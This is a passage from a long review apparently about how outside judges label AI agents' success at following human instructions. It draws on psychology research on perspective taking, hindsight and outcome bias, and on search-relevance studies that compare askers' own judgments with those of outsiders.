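| What the instructor could see | No, this takes an image from the instructor's position |
| Glances, nods and objects held up | No, though video of the instructor would capture many of them |
| What the instructor thought the agent knew or remembered | Only in part, because people rarely state such assumptions |
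| A chance to ask what the instructor meant | No |

The third row may matter more than it seems, because it covers people in roughly the position of a judge with a complete transcript and no images. In Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark's experiment, these people heard all six rounds without seeing the figures. Directors treated them much like newcomers, and even used more words with them than with newcomers.

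A judge also has to be able to use the extra text. Wang and colleagues gave seven vision-language models transcripts of ten pairs of people matching pictures of dogs and baskets over four rounds. The human matchers made no errors. The three strongest models, from 2024 and early 2025, averaged between 46% and 77% accuracy, depending on the round and the pictures, and didn't consistently improve as they read more of a pair's conversations. When GPT-4o received all four transcripts at once, its accuracy in the last round fell by 20 to 26 points. It did almost 16 points better on the first round of dogs when it received one description at a time. Newer models may do much better, and the study had no human overhearers to compare the models with. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model judge will recover the common ground just because the relevant conversation is in its input.

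Labeling also differs from these experiments because the addressee is an AI agent, which may understand the instructor no better than the judge does. For example, an instructor may say "put it where you put it yesterday" without realizing that the agent keeps no memory between sessions. The intended goal is still yesterday's spot, so the judge needs the history the instructor had in mind, even if the agent has no access to it.

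### Explicit instructions and replayed recordings

There is good reason to doubt that any of this applies to most labeled requests. People may speak more explicitly to a machine than to a friend, and a judge can replay a recording as often as needed. If the instruction contains everything that matters, an outsider should understand it as well as anyone.

The experiments above give little evidence that replaying a conversation is enough to understand it. Late overhearers who controlled the tape still did badly, and so did builders who could rewind instructions made for them. Replay helps a judge who missed a word or an action, but it doesn't supply the information that a phrase like "near me" leaves out.

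The stronger point is that people may be more explicit when they get no feedback. Clark and Krych cite a 1966 experiment by Krauss and Weinheimer in which speakers who got no feedback described things more elaborately. They also observe that novelists and reporters are understood without immediate feedback, apparently because they have learned to write for readers who can't ask questions. Someone who types an instruction and walks away may also be more explicit to some extent, especially with practice.

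Most of the direct evidence on how people adapt their language to machines predates today's agents. Catchpole describes a 2006 study by Pearson and colleagues in which people reused a computer's terms more often when it looked old and unsophisticated than when it looked advanced, although it behaved the same way in both cases. The researchers thought people were adapting to what they assumed was its limited language ability. If that is right, people may become less careful as agents seem more capable. Customers' prompts to InstructGPT already left a lot unsaid.

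People also don't reliably notice when an instruction is ambiguous. Catchpole discusses an experiment by Haywood, Pickering and Branigan (2005) in which participants told a partner how to move objects around a grid. "Put the penguin in the cup on the star" is ambiguous if one penguin is in a cup and another is beside an empty cup. Adding "that's" before "in the cup" removes the ambiguity. Speakers added it more often when the layout made it necessary, but they were influenced more reliably by whether their partner had just used the same construction. Other studies found no tendency to add such words when they were needed. A judge who reads only the sentence can't tell whether there was a second penguin.

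The objection is therefore most convincing for a single typed instruction to an unfamiliar agent, when the instruction uses ordinary names and the judge can see the same screen as the instructor. It becomes weaker as the instructor and agent work together longer. In the conversations that Wang and colleagues used, people's descriptions were already about half as long in the second round as in the first. An agent that remembers its instructor gives that person a reason to shorten requests in the same way, which makes them harder for an outside judge to label.

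## How judges substitute their own knowledge and preferences

An outside judge lacks some of the instructor's knowledge but also brings different tastes, a wider view of the room and knowledge of how the episode ended. Psychologists have studied how people handle such differences by asking them to move candles around a grid, rate surgeons' decisions and guess their partners' opinions. None of the experiments below had anyone label an AI agent's behavior, so applying them to labeling is an inference. A majority vote corrects a mistake only if most judges don't make it, so it also matters how common each mistake is.

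### Starting from one's own point of view

Keysar, Barr and colleagues (2000), in *Taking Perspective in Conversation*, seated participants in front of a 16-slot grid of objects. A "director", secretly a research assistant, sat on the other side and told them which objects to move. The director couldn't see into some of the slots, and participants knew which ones. One grid held three candles, with the smallest in a slot hidden from the director. When he asked for "the small candle", he could only mean the smaller of the two he could see.

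The 20 participants reached for the hidden object in 23% of such trials. In 6% they corrected themselves, and in the other 17% they picked the object up and moved it. They never reached for the hidden slot when it held something that didn't fit the description, such as a toy monkey. The hidden candle also delayed their final choice of the right object by about 1.4 seconds on average. Keysar and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 40 people who had put the objects in the hidden slots themselves. These people still reached for the hidden object 20% of the time.

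Psychologists disagree about how soon listeners take common ground into account. Tanenhaus notes in *Common ground and perspective-taking in real-time language processing* that tracking what is shared might seem to take too much memory and computation to guide understanding as people talk. Keysar and colleagues could not tell whether listeners ignore common ground at first or just give it too little weight. They suspect that either tendency usually does little harm, because speakers tailor their words to their listeners and correct misunderstandings. Judges, like the overhearers described earlier, get neither kind of help.

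Epley, Keysar and colleagues (2004) propose in *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment* that people judge another person's perspective by starting from their own, adjusting in steps, and stopping at the first answer that seems plausible. In one study, 70 students read stories about a man named Tom and then heard a voicemail he had left for a friend. In one story, Tom had either loved or hated a comedian, and his message called the comedian hilarious. The friend didn't know what Tom thought of the comedian. Some students judged whether Tom meant the message sarcastically, and others predicted whether the friend would hear it as sarcastic.

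Students rated Tom's meaning at 0.61 after the negative stories and −0.52 after the positive ones, on a scale from −1 (sincere) to 1 (sarcastic). Their predictions for the friend were 0.34 and −0.27. These two predictions should have been equal, because the friend would hear the same recording either way. The gap was 1.13 in the students' ratings of Tom's meaning and 0.61 in their predictions for the friend, so they made a little less than half of the needed adjustment.

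Time pressure made this worse. In a second study, students who had three seconds to answer expected listeners to hear sarcasm in 66% of messages after negative stories and 28% after positive ones. For students told to take their time, the figures were 50% and 45%, which is not a reliable difference. Annotators who work quickly through a long queue of videos may respond more like the hurried students.

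In the mug example, suppose a judge would personally call anything within six metres "near" but knows that this instructor has a bad back and probably wants the mug within one metre. If the judge adjusts only halfway, they will settle on three and a half metres and wrongly pass a mug left three metres away. A judge whose own limit was two metres and who also adjusted halfway would correctly fail it. These mistakes therefore vary between judges and can partly cancel out in a vote, unless most of the judges have limits as loose as the first judge's.

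Almost all judges are also in a different situation from the instructor. *Egocentric empathy gaps in social interaction and exchange* (Dunning, Van Boven and Loewenstein, 2001) shows that people overestimate how similar their own perspective is to that of someone in a different psychological situation. For example, buyers underestimate how much owning something makes people value it. Van Boven et al. suggest that people first estimate how they would react in the other situation, then adjust for how they differ from the other person. A judge at a desk would have to imagine being settled in an armchair, then allow for how this instructor differs from them. If people at desks tend to underestimate how unwelcome a short walk is, most judges will be too lenient about the mug.

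### Knowing more than the instructor

The curse of knowledge is the difficulty of setting aside something you know when you predict what a less informed person will think. The voicemail study is one example, since the students knew how Tom felt and the friend didn't. Epley and colleagues also ran a taste test in which 61 students tried Coke and Pepsi after learning which was which. The students then estimated how many uninformed tasters could tell the two apart. Their average estimate was 65%, but a separate group of 32 uninformed tasters had been right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. When the researchers offered a $50 gift certificate for the most accurate estimate, the average fell to 54%.

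Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated a related effect, hindsight bias, in 1975. He told people how a story had ended and asked them to predict how likely others who didn't know the ending would think that outcome was. They predicted higher probabilities than those others actually gave.

Judges of AI agents can easily know more than the instructor, which can lead them to misjudge what the instructor wanted. Suppose an instructor asks an agent to move a mug of tea, not knowing that the tea is cold. A judge who learns this from the agent's log and can't set it aside may conclude that the instructor can't have wanted that mug, and mark a failure even though the agent put it exactly where the instructor meant.

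Extra knowledge can also distort judgments about whether the agent was at fault. If the instructor said "near me" but the task sheet says "within reach", a judge who has read the sheet will tend to find the instruction clearer than it was. If the agent leaves the mug three metres away, the judge will correctly mark a failure but may blame the agent too much for misunderstanding. This is also a reason to have someone other than its writer check a benchmark instruction for ambiguity, as *OSReward* did.

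If judges have all read the same log or task sheet, most of them will make these mistakes, so adding more judges won't help much. Withholding the log or task sheet might help, but the log could also contain the conversation that explains what "near me" meant.

### Judging a decision by how it turned out

People also tend to rate a decision more highly when it turns out well, which psychologists call outcome bias. An outcome can be legitimate evidence about a decision when the decision-maker knew things the judge doesn't. For example, a patient's death might suggest that the surgeon ignored a warning sign. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, tried to rule this out by giving participants all the relevant information that the decision-maker had.

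In the first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decided to go ahead with a bypass operation for a man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. Students gave this decision an average of 0.85 if the man survived and −0.05 if he died. Across all the matched cases, the gap between good and bad outcomes was 0.70 points. The researchers asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count, and seven said no, but those seven still showed the bias.

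Students may have suspected that the physician knew more than the description mentioned, so a later experiment used gambles with stated odds. In one, a man turned down a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his decision at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost.

In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people, after publishing their study plan. Each person saw only one ending. The average rating of the decision was 1.78 when the operation succeeded and 0.68 when it failed. This strongly supports the effect in this case, though the replication used only one medical story.

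Most of the original students thought they should ignore the outcome, but the people in the replication didn't. When asked whether they should take it into account, they averaged more than 4 on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes). Only 44 people leaned toward no, and they showed the bias too. Judges may see nothing wrong with considering the outcome unless someone tells them otherwise.

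A success label is supposed to depend on the outcome, so outcome bias is mainly a problem when judges assess the agent's choices, such as whether a step was sensible or whether the agent should have asked a question. Suppose the agent can't tell what "near me" means and leaves the mug on the far table without asking. In one recording, the instructor walks over and drinks the tea. In another, the instructor asks the agent to bring it closer. The agent made the same decision with the same information both times, but judges will probably be more critical of its failure to ask in the second recording. The instructor's reaction shows whether the placement was right, but not how good the agent's decision was given what it knew at the time.

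The bias can also affect success labels. In the earlier example of the toddler at the chair, a judge may label the episode a success because leaving the hot tea out of reach turned out well, even though the agent missed the intended goal. The ending is likely to influence everyone who watches it in the same direction, so adding judges won't fix the label. But luck varies between episodes, so an average over many episodes should be less affected.

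### Guessing what one person was thinking

A judge can avoid all these mistakes and still guess wrong. The psychologist William Ickes studied empathic accuracy, which is how accurately people infer what someone else is thinking and feeling. In his best-known method, people watch a recording of their own conversation and write down what they had been thinking at specific moments. Others then watch the recording and try to guess what they wrote. This is similar to a judge's task, and the guesses can be checked against the person's own account.

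Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018), in *Perspective Mistaking*, cite Ickes among researchers who find that people understand others' minds better than chance but far from perfectly. Their own experiments suggest that accuracy depends heavily on what people have to guess. Participants with no special instructions identified the emotion in about 18 to 20 of 24 photographs of faces. They did much worse at predicting how someone would answer 21 opinion statements on a seven-point scale, where random guessing would get three right. Romantic partners predicted 4.6 answers exactly on average, and strangers who had just had a short conversation predicted 3.4 but thought they had got about eight right.

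Judges are usually strangers to the instructor, but they also have a request and a recording, so these figures don't measure how often labels are wrong. They show that a stranger may know little about a person's particular preferences and can easily overestimate how much they know. A judge might correctly see that the instructor was tired but not know whether they were thinking "I don't want to get up" or "I want that out of the kitchen".

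Without other evidence, judges will probably make different guesses about such thoughts, so this error is more random than the curse of knowledge, unless they rely on the same stereotype.

### Being told to imagine the other person

An obvious remedy, which some annotation projects use, is to tell judges to imagine being the user. When Eyal and colleagues described similar experiments to 336 people, about 68% expected participants who took the other person's perspective to be more accurate.

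The researchers compared this kind of instruction with a control condition in 25 experiments. In the first 15, participants judged strangers' emotions from faces, eyes or posture, or tried to spot fake smiles and lies. The perspective-taking group had to take the other person's perspective "as if you were that person". They reported trying harder to do this than the control group and took longer to answer, but were slightly less accurate overall, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. In the next nine experiments, people mostly predicted the tastes and opinions of partners or of strangers they had just met. Perspective taking made them slightly less accurate on one measure and made no reliable difference on two others.

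Across all 25 experiments, the average effect of perspective taking was −0.23 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.32 to −0.13. Results varied between experiments, and perspective taking clearly helped in one that used fake smiles. The evidence that it does harm is therefore weaker than the evidence that it doesn't generally help.

The last experiment also tested what happens when people can ask. The researchers recruited 104 couples who had been together for an average of ten years. One partner predicted how the other would rate 20 opinion statements on a seven-point scale.

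| What the predicting partner did first | Average error, in scale points | Exact answers out of 20 | Exact answers they thought they had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used whatever strategy seemed best | 1.46 | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined and wrote about a day in the partner's life | 1.71 | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked the partner about half the statements (two groups) | 1.15 and 1.21 | 7.4 and 6.4 | 14.5 and 13.5 |
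| Asked the partner about all the statements | 0.88 | 8.6 | 14.8 |

Asking helped a lot, although partners talked for only five minutes and didn't give each other numbers. People who asked about half the statements improved only on that half. The researchers had expected this because the statements were designed to be unrelated. An instructor's requests may have more in common, so learning what the instructor means by "near me" could help a judge with later requests.

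People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. On average, they thought they had predicted 13.7 answers exactly but had predicted only 6.2, and this overconfidence didn't differ reliably between the groups. A developer who kept only the labels that judges felt sure about might therefore gain little. The review *Through a looking glass darkly* also concludes that people seem largely unable to tell when they are using an effective strategy for understanding someone else.

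Perspective taking did help with one kind of problem. In four experiments, participants read about a girl who puts her violin in a blue container and leaves, after which her sister moves it to a red one. Participants told to take the girl's perspective thought it less likely that she would look in the red container first. They already knew that she was unaware of the move, and the instruction apparently helped them use that knowledge. A similar instruction might remind a judge that the instructor doesn't know the tea is cold, but the judge can't learn from it how far this instructor is willing to walk.

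The control groups also had to predict another person's thoughts or answers, so the results don't show what would happen with judges who would otherwise ask themselves, "Would I be satisfied with this?" Telling those judges to consider the instructor would at least direct them to the right question. But these experiments give little reason to expect that judges already trying to answer that question would become more accurate by trying harder to imagine the instructor's perspective.

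### When judges are right to project

Judges who rely on their own preferences aren't always making a mistake. Eyal and colleagues describe a 1987 study by Stephen Hoch in which married people would have predicted their spouses' preferences more accurately if they had assumed that their spouses agreed with them. In several of their own experiments, Eyal and colleagues told some participants to make the same assumption. These participants relied more on their own answers than the control group did but weren't reliably less accurate.

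A simple model shows when projection makes sense. Let $x_I$ be the greatest distance at which the instructor would accept the mug, and $x_J$ the greatest distance the judge would accept. Suppose both come from populations with the same mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and that their correlation across pairs of judges and instructors is $\rho$. The expected squared error from projecting is

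$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x_J - x_I)^2\big] = 2\sigma^2(1-\rho).$$

A judge who ignores their own preference and uses the population mean has an expected squared error of $\sigma^2$. Projection is therefore better when $\rho > \tfrac{1}{2}$, meaning that the judge and instructor tend to be fairly similar. But judges may not know the population mean. If a judge's estimate of it is off by $b$, the error from using that estimate rises to $\sigma^2 + b^2$, and projection is better whenever

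$$b^2 > \sigma^2(1-2\rho).$$

For example, if $\sigma$ is one metre and $\rho = 0.4$, projection is more accurate once the judge's estimate of the mean is off by more than about 45 centimetres. So projection can be a reasonable default when a judge knows little about what other people want.

A judge who knows the mean can do better than either method by combining the mean with their own preference. The best linear estimate is $\mu + \rho(x_J - \mu)$. If the mean limit is 2 metres, the judge's own limit is 3.5 metres and $\rho = 0.4$, the estimate is 2.6 metres. The judge should therefore fail a mug left three metres away, even though that is within their own limit.

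The model assumes that judges and instructors have the same preferences on average. If most instructors use a robot because walking is difficult for them, and most judges walk easily, the judges' limits will tend to be too generous, even if the judges all agree.

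## Search and conversation studies comparing askers with outsiders

To find out how often outside judges misread someone's intent, researchers need that person's own verdict on the same result. Search researchers have collected such verdicts for decades. In their studies, the asker corresponds to the instructor and the search engine to the agent. An outsider judges the results using whatever the asker wrote down.

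### Different labels, similar rankings

The best-known comparisons come from TREC, a series of search evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Don’t Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024) describes the usual procedure. Several search systems return their top documents for a topic, the organizers combine these into a pool, and the person who invented the topic decides which documents are relevant. These are first-party labels, although that person may have invented the topic just for the evaluation and not needed an answer.

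Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, tested whether it matters who does the judging. The main experiment used 48 topics from the fourth TREC. According to NIST's slides, each topic had a primary assessor and two secondary ones, from a group of 14. Overlap, a common measure of agreement, is the number of documents both judges call relevant divided by the number that at least one does. Voorhees found values of around 0.4, which means that two judges who each mark 100 documents as relevant have only about 57 in common.

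Voorhees then ranked the competing systems using different combinations of the judges' labels. The rankings had an average Kendall's tau of 0.938, as NIST reports. Kendall's tau compares two rankings pair by pair:

$$\tau_K = 1 - \frac{2D}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs of systems and $D$ is the number of pairs that the two rankings put in opposite orders. A value of 0.938 means that changing the judges reversed only about 3% of the pairs.

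Systems can keep the same ranking even when many labels are disputed, as the agents in the Standardised Test Suite did, because a stricter judge lowers every system's score. A stable ranking does not show whether the labels are good enough for training.

The topics in the fourth TREC were fairly short, but Voorhees reached similar conclusions with longer topics from the sixth. Each of those had a title, a description and a narrative explaining what would count as relevant, averaging about 88 words in total. Most judges of AI agents get less help than that, and a judge who has only "put the mug near me" will probably misread what the asker wants more often than one who has 88 words explaining it.

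### Which outsiders do the judging

Bailey, Craswell and colleagues (2008), in *Relevance assessment*, compared three groups of judges. Gold judges are task experts who invented the topic, silver judges are experts who didn't invent it, and bronze judges are non-experts who didn't invent it. The three groups' labels agreed poorly, and switching groups changed systems' scores and rankings slightly but consistently. The researchers preferred gold judges and concluded that bronze judges might not be an adequate substitute. The abstract in NIST's listing of the same paper, under Soboroff, Bailey and colleagues (2008), is milder and concludes that bronze judges may be able to substitute if researchers are cautious about comparing systems. Both abstracts describe the same results, so they differ mainly on how much a small change in the rankings matters.

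Outsiders who lack expertise may rely too much on a request's literal wording. Chouldechova and Mease describe a 2008 study by Kinney and colleagues, who compared generalist judges with experts on programming and biomedical queries. The generalists seemed to pay too much attention to how prominently the query's keywords appeared on a page. A judge of an AI agent could similarly give too much weight to whether the agent's actions match the words of the request.

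A newer comparison suggests that the outsiders' care and experience matter too. In *On the Ordering of Pooled Web Pages, Gold Assessments, and Bronze Assessments*, Sakai, Tao and colleagues (2023) built a web search test with 50 topics based on their own interests, such as "Is lily poisonous to cats?" The seven researchers judged the results for their own topics. Two groups of outsiders, five students in Japan and five professional labelers in China, judged the same results. Each of the 10,333 topic-document pairs therefore had one first-party label and two third-party labels.

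The professionals took about 41 seconds per document, the topic creators 26 and the students 21. On the 25 topics where everyone saw the documents in the same order, Sakai and colleagues used each group's labels to rank 18 sets of search results on each of four quality measures.

| Outsiders compared with the topic creators | Kendall's tau, lowest to highest | Share of pairs in the opposite order |
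|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.25 to 0.49 | about 38% to 26% |
| Professional labelers | 0.52 to 0.80 | about 24% to 10% |

With only 18 sets of results, these estimates are imprecise, but the students' labels reversed more than a third of the pairs on one measure, so similar rankings aren't guaranteed. How similar the rankings are depends on who the outsiders are, how the researchers calculate the score, and how much the systems really differ.

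The researchers also split the topics in half at random and checked how much each group's ranking changed. On the two steadier measures, the professionals' labels gave more consistent rankings than the topic creators' labels. This result concerns reliability. A professional who applies one sensible interpretation of "relevant" to every topic could produce steadier rankings than a group of askers who all want slightly different things, even if the askers' labels are more valid.

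### Outsiders compared with other outsiders

Many newer search tests don't have first-party labels. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) repeated Voorhees's test on the still widely used 2019 TREC Deep Learning collection. The collection's 43 queries came from Bing's logs, so the original judges hadn't asked the questions. The queries averaged about eight words and had no description or narrative. Judges graded each passage on a four-point scale from non-relevant to perfectly relevant.

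Parry and colleagues recruited eight search researchers as new judges and assigned two to each query. The new judges agreed poorly with the original ones. On the four-point scale, Fleiss' kappa was between 0.17 and 0.28, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Much of the disagreement came from the finer scale. When Parry and colleagues reduced the grades to relevant or not relevant, overlap with the original labels was 0.45 to 0.48, roughly what Voorhees had found.

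Judges who disagreed sometimes made very different guesses about who was asking. For the query "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy" (dysarthria is difficulty speaking clearly), one judge imagined someone who wanted to know how the condition would affect their brother or sister. The other rejected nearly every passage, imagining someone with medical knowledge who only needed the connection between the two conditions. Both guesses are reasonable, and nobody could check which was right because the query came from an anonymous Bing user.

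System rankings were again stable, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.88 to 0.90 between the new and original labels. But both sets of labels came from outsiders, so their agreement doesn't show that either group understood what Bing users wanted.

The new judges also agreed with each other much more than with the original judges. Their overlap with each other was between 0.71 and 0.89 on the two-point scale, probably in part because they were all search researchers working from the same guidelines. A developer who measured agreement only within that group would have found it high and missed the disagreement with the original judges.

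Disagreement between judges also limits what a test can measure. Parry and colleagues ranked the passages for each query by the new judges' average grades, as if the judges were a search engine. They scored this ranking against the original labels with nDCG@10, which gives more credit for putting the best passages near the top of the first ten results. The judges' ranking scored 0.81 out of a possible 1, and the best search systems had already reached 0.78 to 0.80.

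Parry and colleagues therefore suggest treating 0.81 as a practical ceiling for this test. A system that scores higher may have learned the original judges' particular opinions rather than improved at search. Another NIST presentation credits Voorhees with an earlier estimate that disagreement between judges limits systems to about 65% precision at 65% recall, meaning that about 65% of the documents a system returns are relevant and it finds 65% of all relevant documents.

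The ceiling limits scores measured with these labels, not how good a search engine can be. A system that gave every Bing user what they wanted could still score well below 1, because the original judges had to guess what that was. It might even score below a weaker system whose results matched the judges' guesses.

### People judging their own searches

Wakeling, Halvey and colleagues (2016), in *A Comparison of Primary and Secondary Relevance Judgements for Real-Life Topics*, used questions that people wanted to answer for themselves. They asked 20 people, mostly staff and students at the University of Sheffield, for two searches each that they had recently done or were about to do. One had to be closed, meaning it probably had a single clear answer, and the other had to be open. Participants described what they were looking for, why they wanted it, and what would make a page relevant, in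 about 86 words on average.

For 16 of the searches, the asker and five outsiders each labeled the same 15 web pages relevant or not relevant. An outsider's label matched the asker's 79% of the time. Agreement was 84% for closed searches, such as the year the original Vienna State Opera House was completed, and 75% for open ones, such as what led to the recession that began in 2008.

This is one of the most direct measurements of how well outsiders judge on someone else's behalf. The 79% agreement is fairly good, though chance agreement would be about 50% because askers marked a little under half of the pages as relevant. The outsiders also had a long, structured description from an asker who had been told to explain what another person would need to know to do the search.

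The majority vote of five outsiders matched the asker 79% of the time, no more often than a single outsider did. If each outsider had been right 79% of the time on every page and had made mistakes independently, Condorcet's formula would put the majority at about 93%. Some pages were probably harder to judge than others, and several outsiders seem to have made the same mistake about them. The askers' own mistakes may also have contributed, since adding outsiders wouldn't help match a label the asker got wrong.

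In interviews, several outsiders said they weren't sure whether to interpret the description literally or broadly, which may partly explain what went wrong. One marked a page as relevant even though it didn't contain the two film release dates the asker wanted, because the outsider thought the asker would find it useful anyway. This outsider was guessing what the asker would endorse on seeing the page rather than what they had asked for.

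Askers rated their knowledge of their own topics at 5.3 on average on a seven-point scale, while outsiders rated theirs at 2.1. Yet outsiders who knew more about a topic, or were more interested in it, didn't agree with the asker significantly more often. This doesn't fit easily with the studies that favor expert judges, but few outsiders in this experiment claimed to know much, so an effect would have been hard to detect. It may also be that knowing about finance doesn't help much in guessing which explanation of the recession a particular person wants.

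Outsiders were less confident than askers, averaging 5.7 versus 6.3 on a seven-point scale. The gap was large for the open question about the recession (4.6 versus 7.0) and almost nonexistent for the opera house. So the outsiders had at least some sense of which requests were harder to interpret, unlike the people in the opinion-guessing experiments described earlier, whose confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. But participants struggled to explain what their confidence ratings meant. Some based them on how quickly they had decided or how reliable the page looked, neither of which is much evidence of the asker's intent.

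### A blind test of owners and non-owners

Chouldechova and Mease ran the largest of these comparisons, using 23,530 queries that paid assessors had contributed from their own search histories. They call the person who contributed a query its owner. In six experiments, assessors saw a query and two sets of ten search results side by side, and chose one set or said they had no preference. Each query went to its owner and to five other assessors. Nothing on the screen identified the owner, so owners could recognize their queries only from memory.

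The instructions told everyone to choose the side they would prefer if they had issued the query. Non-owners were therefore already trying to take the user's perspective, so the experiments measure what owning the query adds beyond that instruction.

In the first five experiments, the researchers deliberately made one set of results worse. They assumed that Google's ranking is better on average than an altered version of it. An assessor scored 1 for preferring the better set, 0 for no preference and −1 for preferring the worse one. The table shows how many assessors of each kind the researchers would have needed to identify the better set at the 95% confidence level.

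| Experiment | Better set | Worse set | Owners needed | Non-owners needed | Significant difference between owners and non-owners? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google's first result, then its 12th to 20th | The first result, then the 42nd to 50th | 19 | 24 | Yes |
| 2 | Google's top ten | The top ten, with two of results 2–5 swapped with two of results 6–10 | 191 | 322 | Yes |
| 3 | Google's top ten | The 11th and 12th results inserted in second and third place | 60 | 60 | No |
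| 4 | The same as in experiment 1 | That set, with the 21st result inserted in fifth place | 1,381 | 1,545 | No |
| 5 | Google's top ten for a query of five or more words | The top ten for the same query without its third word | 24 | 43 | Yes |
| 6 | Unknown | Unknown | Not calculated | Not calculated | Yes |

Owners had higher average scores in all five of these experiments, but the difference was statistically significant only in experiments 1, 2 and 5. In experiments 2 and 5, using owners would have reduced the number of assessors by more than 40%.

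These savings make the difference between owners and non-owners look bigger than it was. The number of assessors needed is roughly

$$n > \left(\frac{1.96\,\sigma}{\bar{x}}\right)^2,$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average score and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation. Because the average is squared, a modest increase in it saves a lot of assessors. In experiment 2, for example, going from 322 to 191 assessors takes an average score only about 30% higher relative to its standard deviation. Across the first five experiments, the owners' average was higher by between 0.003 and 0.049 on a scale from −1 to 1. Even the largest difference is what we would see if owners switched from the worse set to the better one on about one query in 40, and otherwise chose as non-owners did.

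The benefit was largest, at 44%, in experiment 5, which also most resembles a misread request. In an example from Chouldechova and Mease, the query "Chase Freedom Mastercard double warranty" loses the word "Mastercard". Someone who doesn't know why the person was searching might not notice that the results for the shortened query answer a slightly different question. Non-owners chose the worse set of results more often than owners did in this experiment, whereas in experiment 1 they mainly said more often that they had no preference.

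Memory could also explain some of the owners' advantage. In experiments 2, 3 and 5, the better set was Google's actual top ten, and each owner had already done that search on Google, so they may have preferred results they recognized. The researchers designed experiment 1 to avoid this problem by using two sets that both differed from what an owner would have seen. Owners still did significantly better. This is the clearest evidence that ownership itself helps, although using owners in that experiment would have reduced the number of assessors needed by only 21%.

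Forgetting would have the opposite effect, because an owner who no longer remembered what they had wanted would judge more like an outsider. The researchers collected queries over 19 weeks and ran the experiments over the following seven, so some owners judged queries they had contributed months earlier.

A more basic limitation is that the experiments treated Google's ranking as correct, though it may be better on average but worse for a particular person. An owner who wanted an obscure page that Google ranked 45th could rightly prefer the "worse" set in experiment 1 and score −1 for it. The experiments therefore show that owners as a group are better at detecting which ranking is better on average. They don't show how often a non-owner chose the wrong set for a particular owner, and Chouldechova and Mease don't report how often owners and non-owners made the same choice.

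Experiment 6 compared two versions of Google's algorithm that the company was considering. Nobody knew which was better, so the significant difference between owners and non-owners shows only that they disagreed, not that the owners were right. Non-owners were fairly negative about the change, while owners were close to neutral, as were measurements from live search traffic. This suggests that non-owners' judgments might have led Google to reject a harmless change. But the researchers couldn't publish the details of the algorithms or the traffic data, and they admit that this makes the argument less than convincing.

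### When the asker's own label is wrong

Askers also misjudge results, so their verdicts are an imperfect standard. According to a NIST presentation, relevance judgments vary even when the same assessor judges again later. Sakai and colleagues could study this directly because they were the askers. They selected 218 documents that the topic's creator had called nonrelevant but both outsiders had called relevant, at least one of them highly relevant, and the creators judged these documents again.

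The askers reversed 102 of the 218 verdicts, or 46.8%. Many of their notes on the newly recognized documents amounted to "I don't know why I missed this". In these cases the asker had misjudged the document, and the outsiders had correctly understood what the asker wanted. In the earlier notation, the first-party label $S(\hat\tau, g)$ was wrong because of $\hat\tau$, even though the judge knew $g$.

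Not every reversal was so clear. One creator wasn't sure whether some pages about chicken recipes counted as pages about chicken breast recipes. The same creator accepted that a page mainly about something else might still be relevant because it mentioned the price of a PlayStation 5. In these cases, the asker seems never to have settled exactly what would count, so the second verdict may be a new decision rather than a correction.

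Sakai and colleagues chose the documents where a mistake was most likely, so the reversal rate of almost half doesn't show how often askers are mistaken overall. The 102 reversals were about 3% of the 3,537 documents that creators had called nonrelevant on these topics, and nobody rechecked most of the others. The creators also didn't recheck the documents they had called relevant and both outsiders had rejected, so the experiment couldn't reveal mistakes in that direction.

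The second round also favored the outsiders in some ways. Creators knew that two people had disagreed with them, which may have made them more willing to change their minds. They also reviewed about ten documents per topic instead of about 207, so they could pay more attention to each one. The share of reversals varied a lot between creators. One changed 2 of 15 verdicts, while another changed 27 of 34.

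Askers can also apply the wrong standard. One of Wakeling and colleagues' participants wondered whether to judge pages as "me and knowing what I was looking for" or as a participant following the written description. An asker who chooses the description ignores the extra knowledge that makes first-party labels valuable. Other participants had already read about their topic and gave some weight to whether a page told them anything new. Their labels partly reflected what they wanted at the time of judging, which may have differed from what they wanted when they started searching.

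Mistakes by askers affect how we should read the agreement figures. Suppose an outsider's label is correct with probability $a$, the asker's own label is wrong with probability $e$, and the two make mistakes independently. With only two possible labels, they will agree with probability

$$A = a(1-e) + (1-a)e, \qquad\text{so}\qquad a = \frac{A-e}{1-2e}.$$

If $A$ is 0.79, as in the Sheffield study, outsiders are right about 82% of the time if askers are wrong 5% of the time, and about 86% if askers are wrong 10% of the time. So careless askers can make outsiders look worse than they are. Outsiders can also look better than they are when both groups miss the same thing, such as a relevant sentence at the bottom of a long page, because they then agree on a wrong label.

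Sakai and colleagues recommend employing both askers and motivated outsiders if the budget allows. That makes sense for finding documents the asker overlooked. But when the two disagree about what the asker wanted, rather than what the document contains, the asker's answer should normally count for more.

### Emotion and satisfaction in conversation

Less evidence comes from conversation and personal writing, and it covers different kinds of judgment. In 2025, researchers compared the emotions outsiders read in a text with the labels writers gave their own work. Agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0 to 0.45. The outsiders included people and language models, so the difficulty isn't limited to human judges.

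When an emotion is rare, an outsider can agree with authors on most texts and still have a kappa of 0. Suppose authors report disgust in 5% of texts, and an outsider picks 5% of texts at random. The two will agree about 90% of the time, mostly because both say "no disgust", but kappa will be 0 and the outsider's labels will be useless for finding the texts whose authors felt disgust. Similarly, if an agent rarely fails, a judge could have a high agreement rate with instructors while missing most of the failures.

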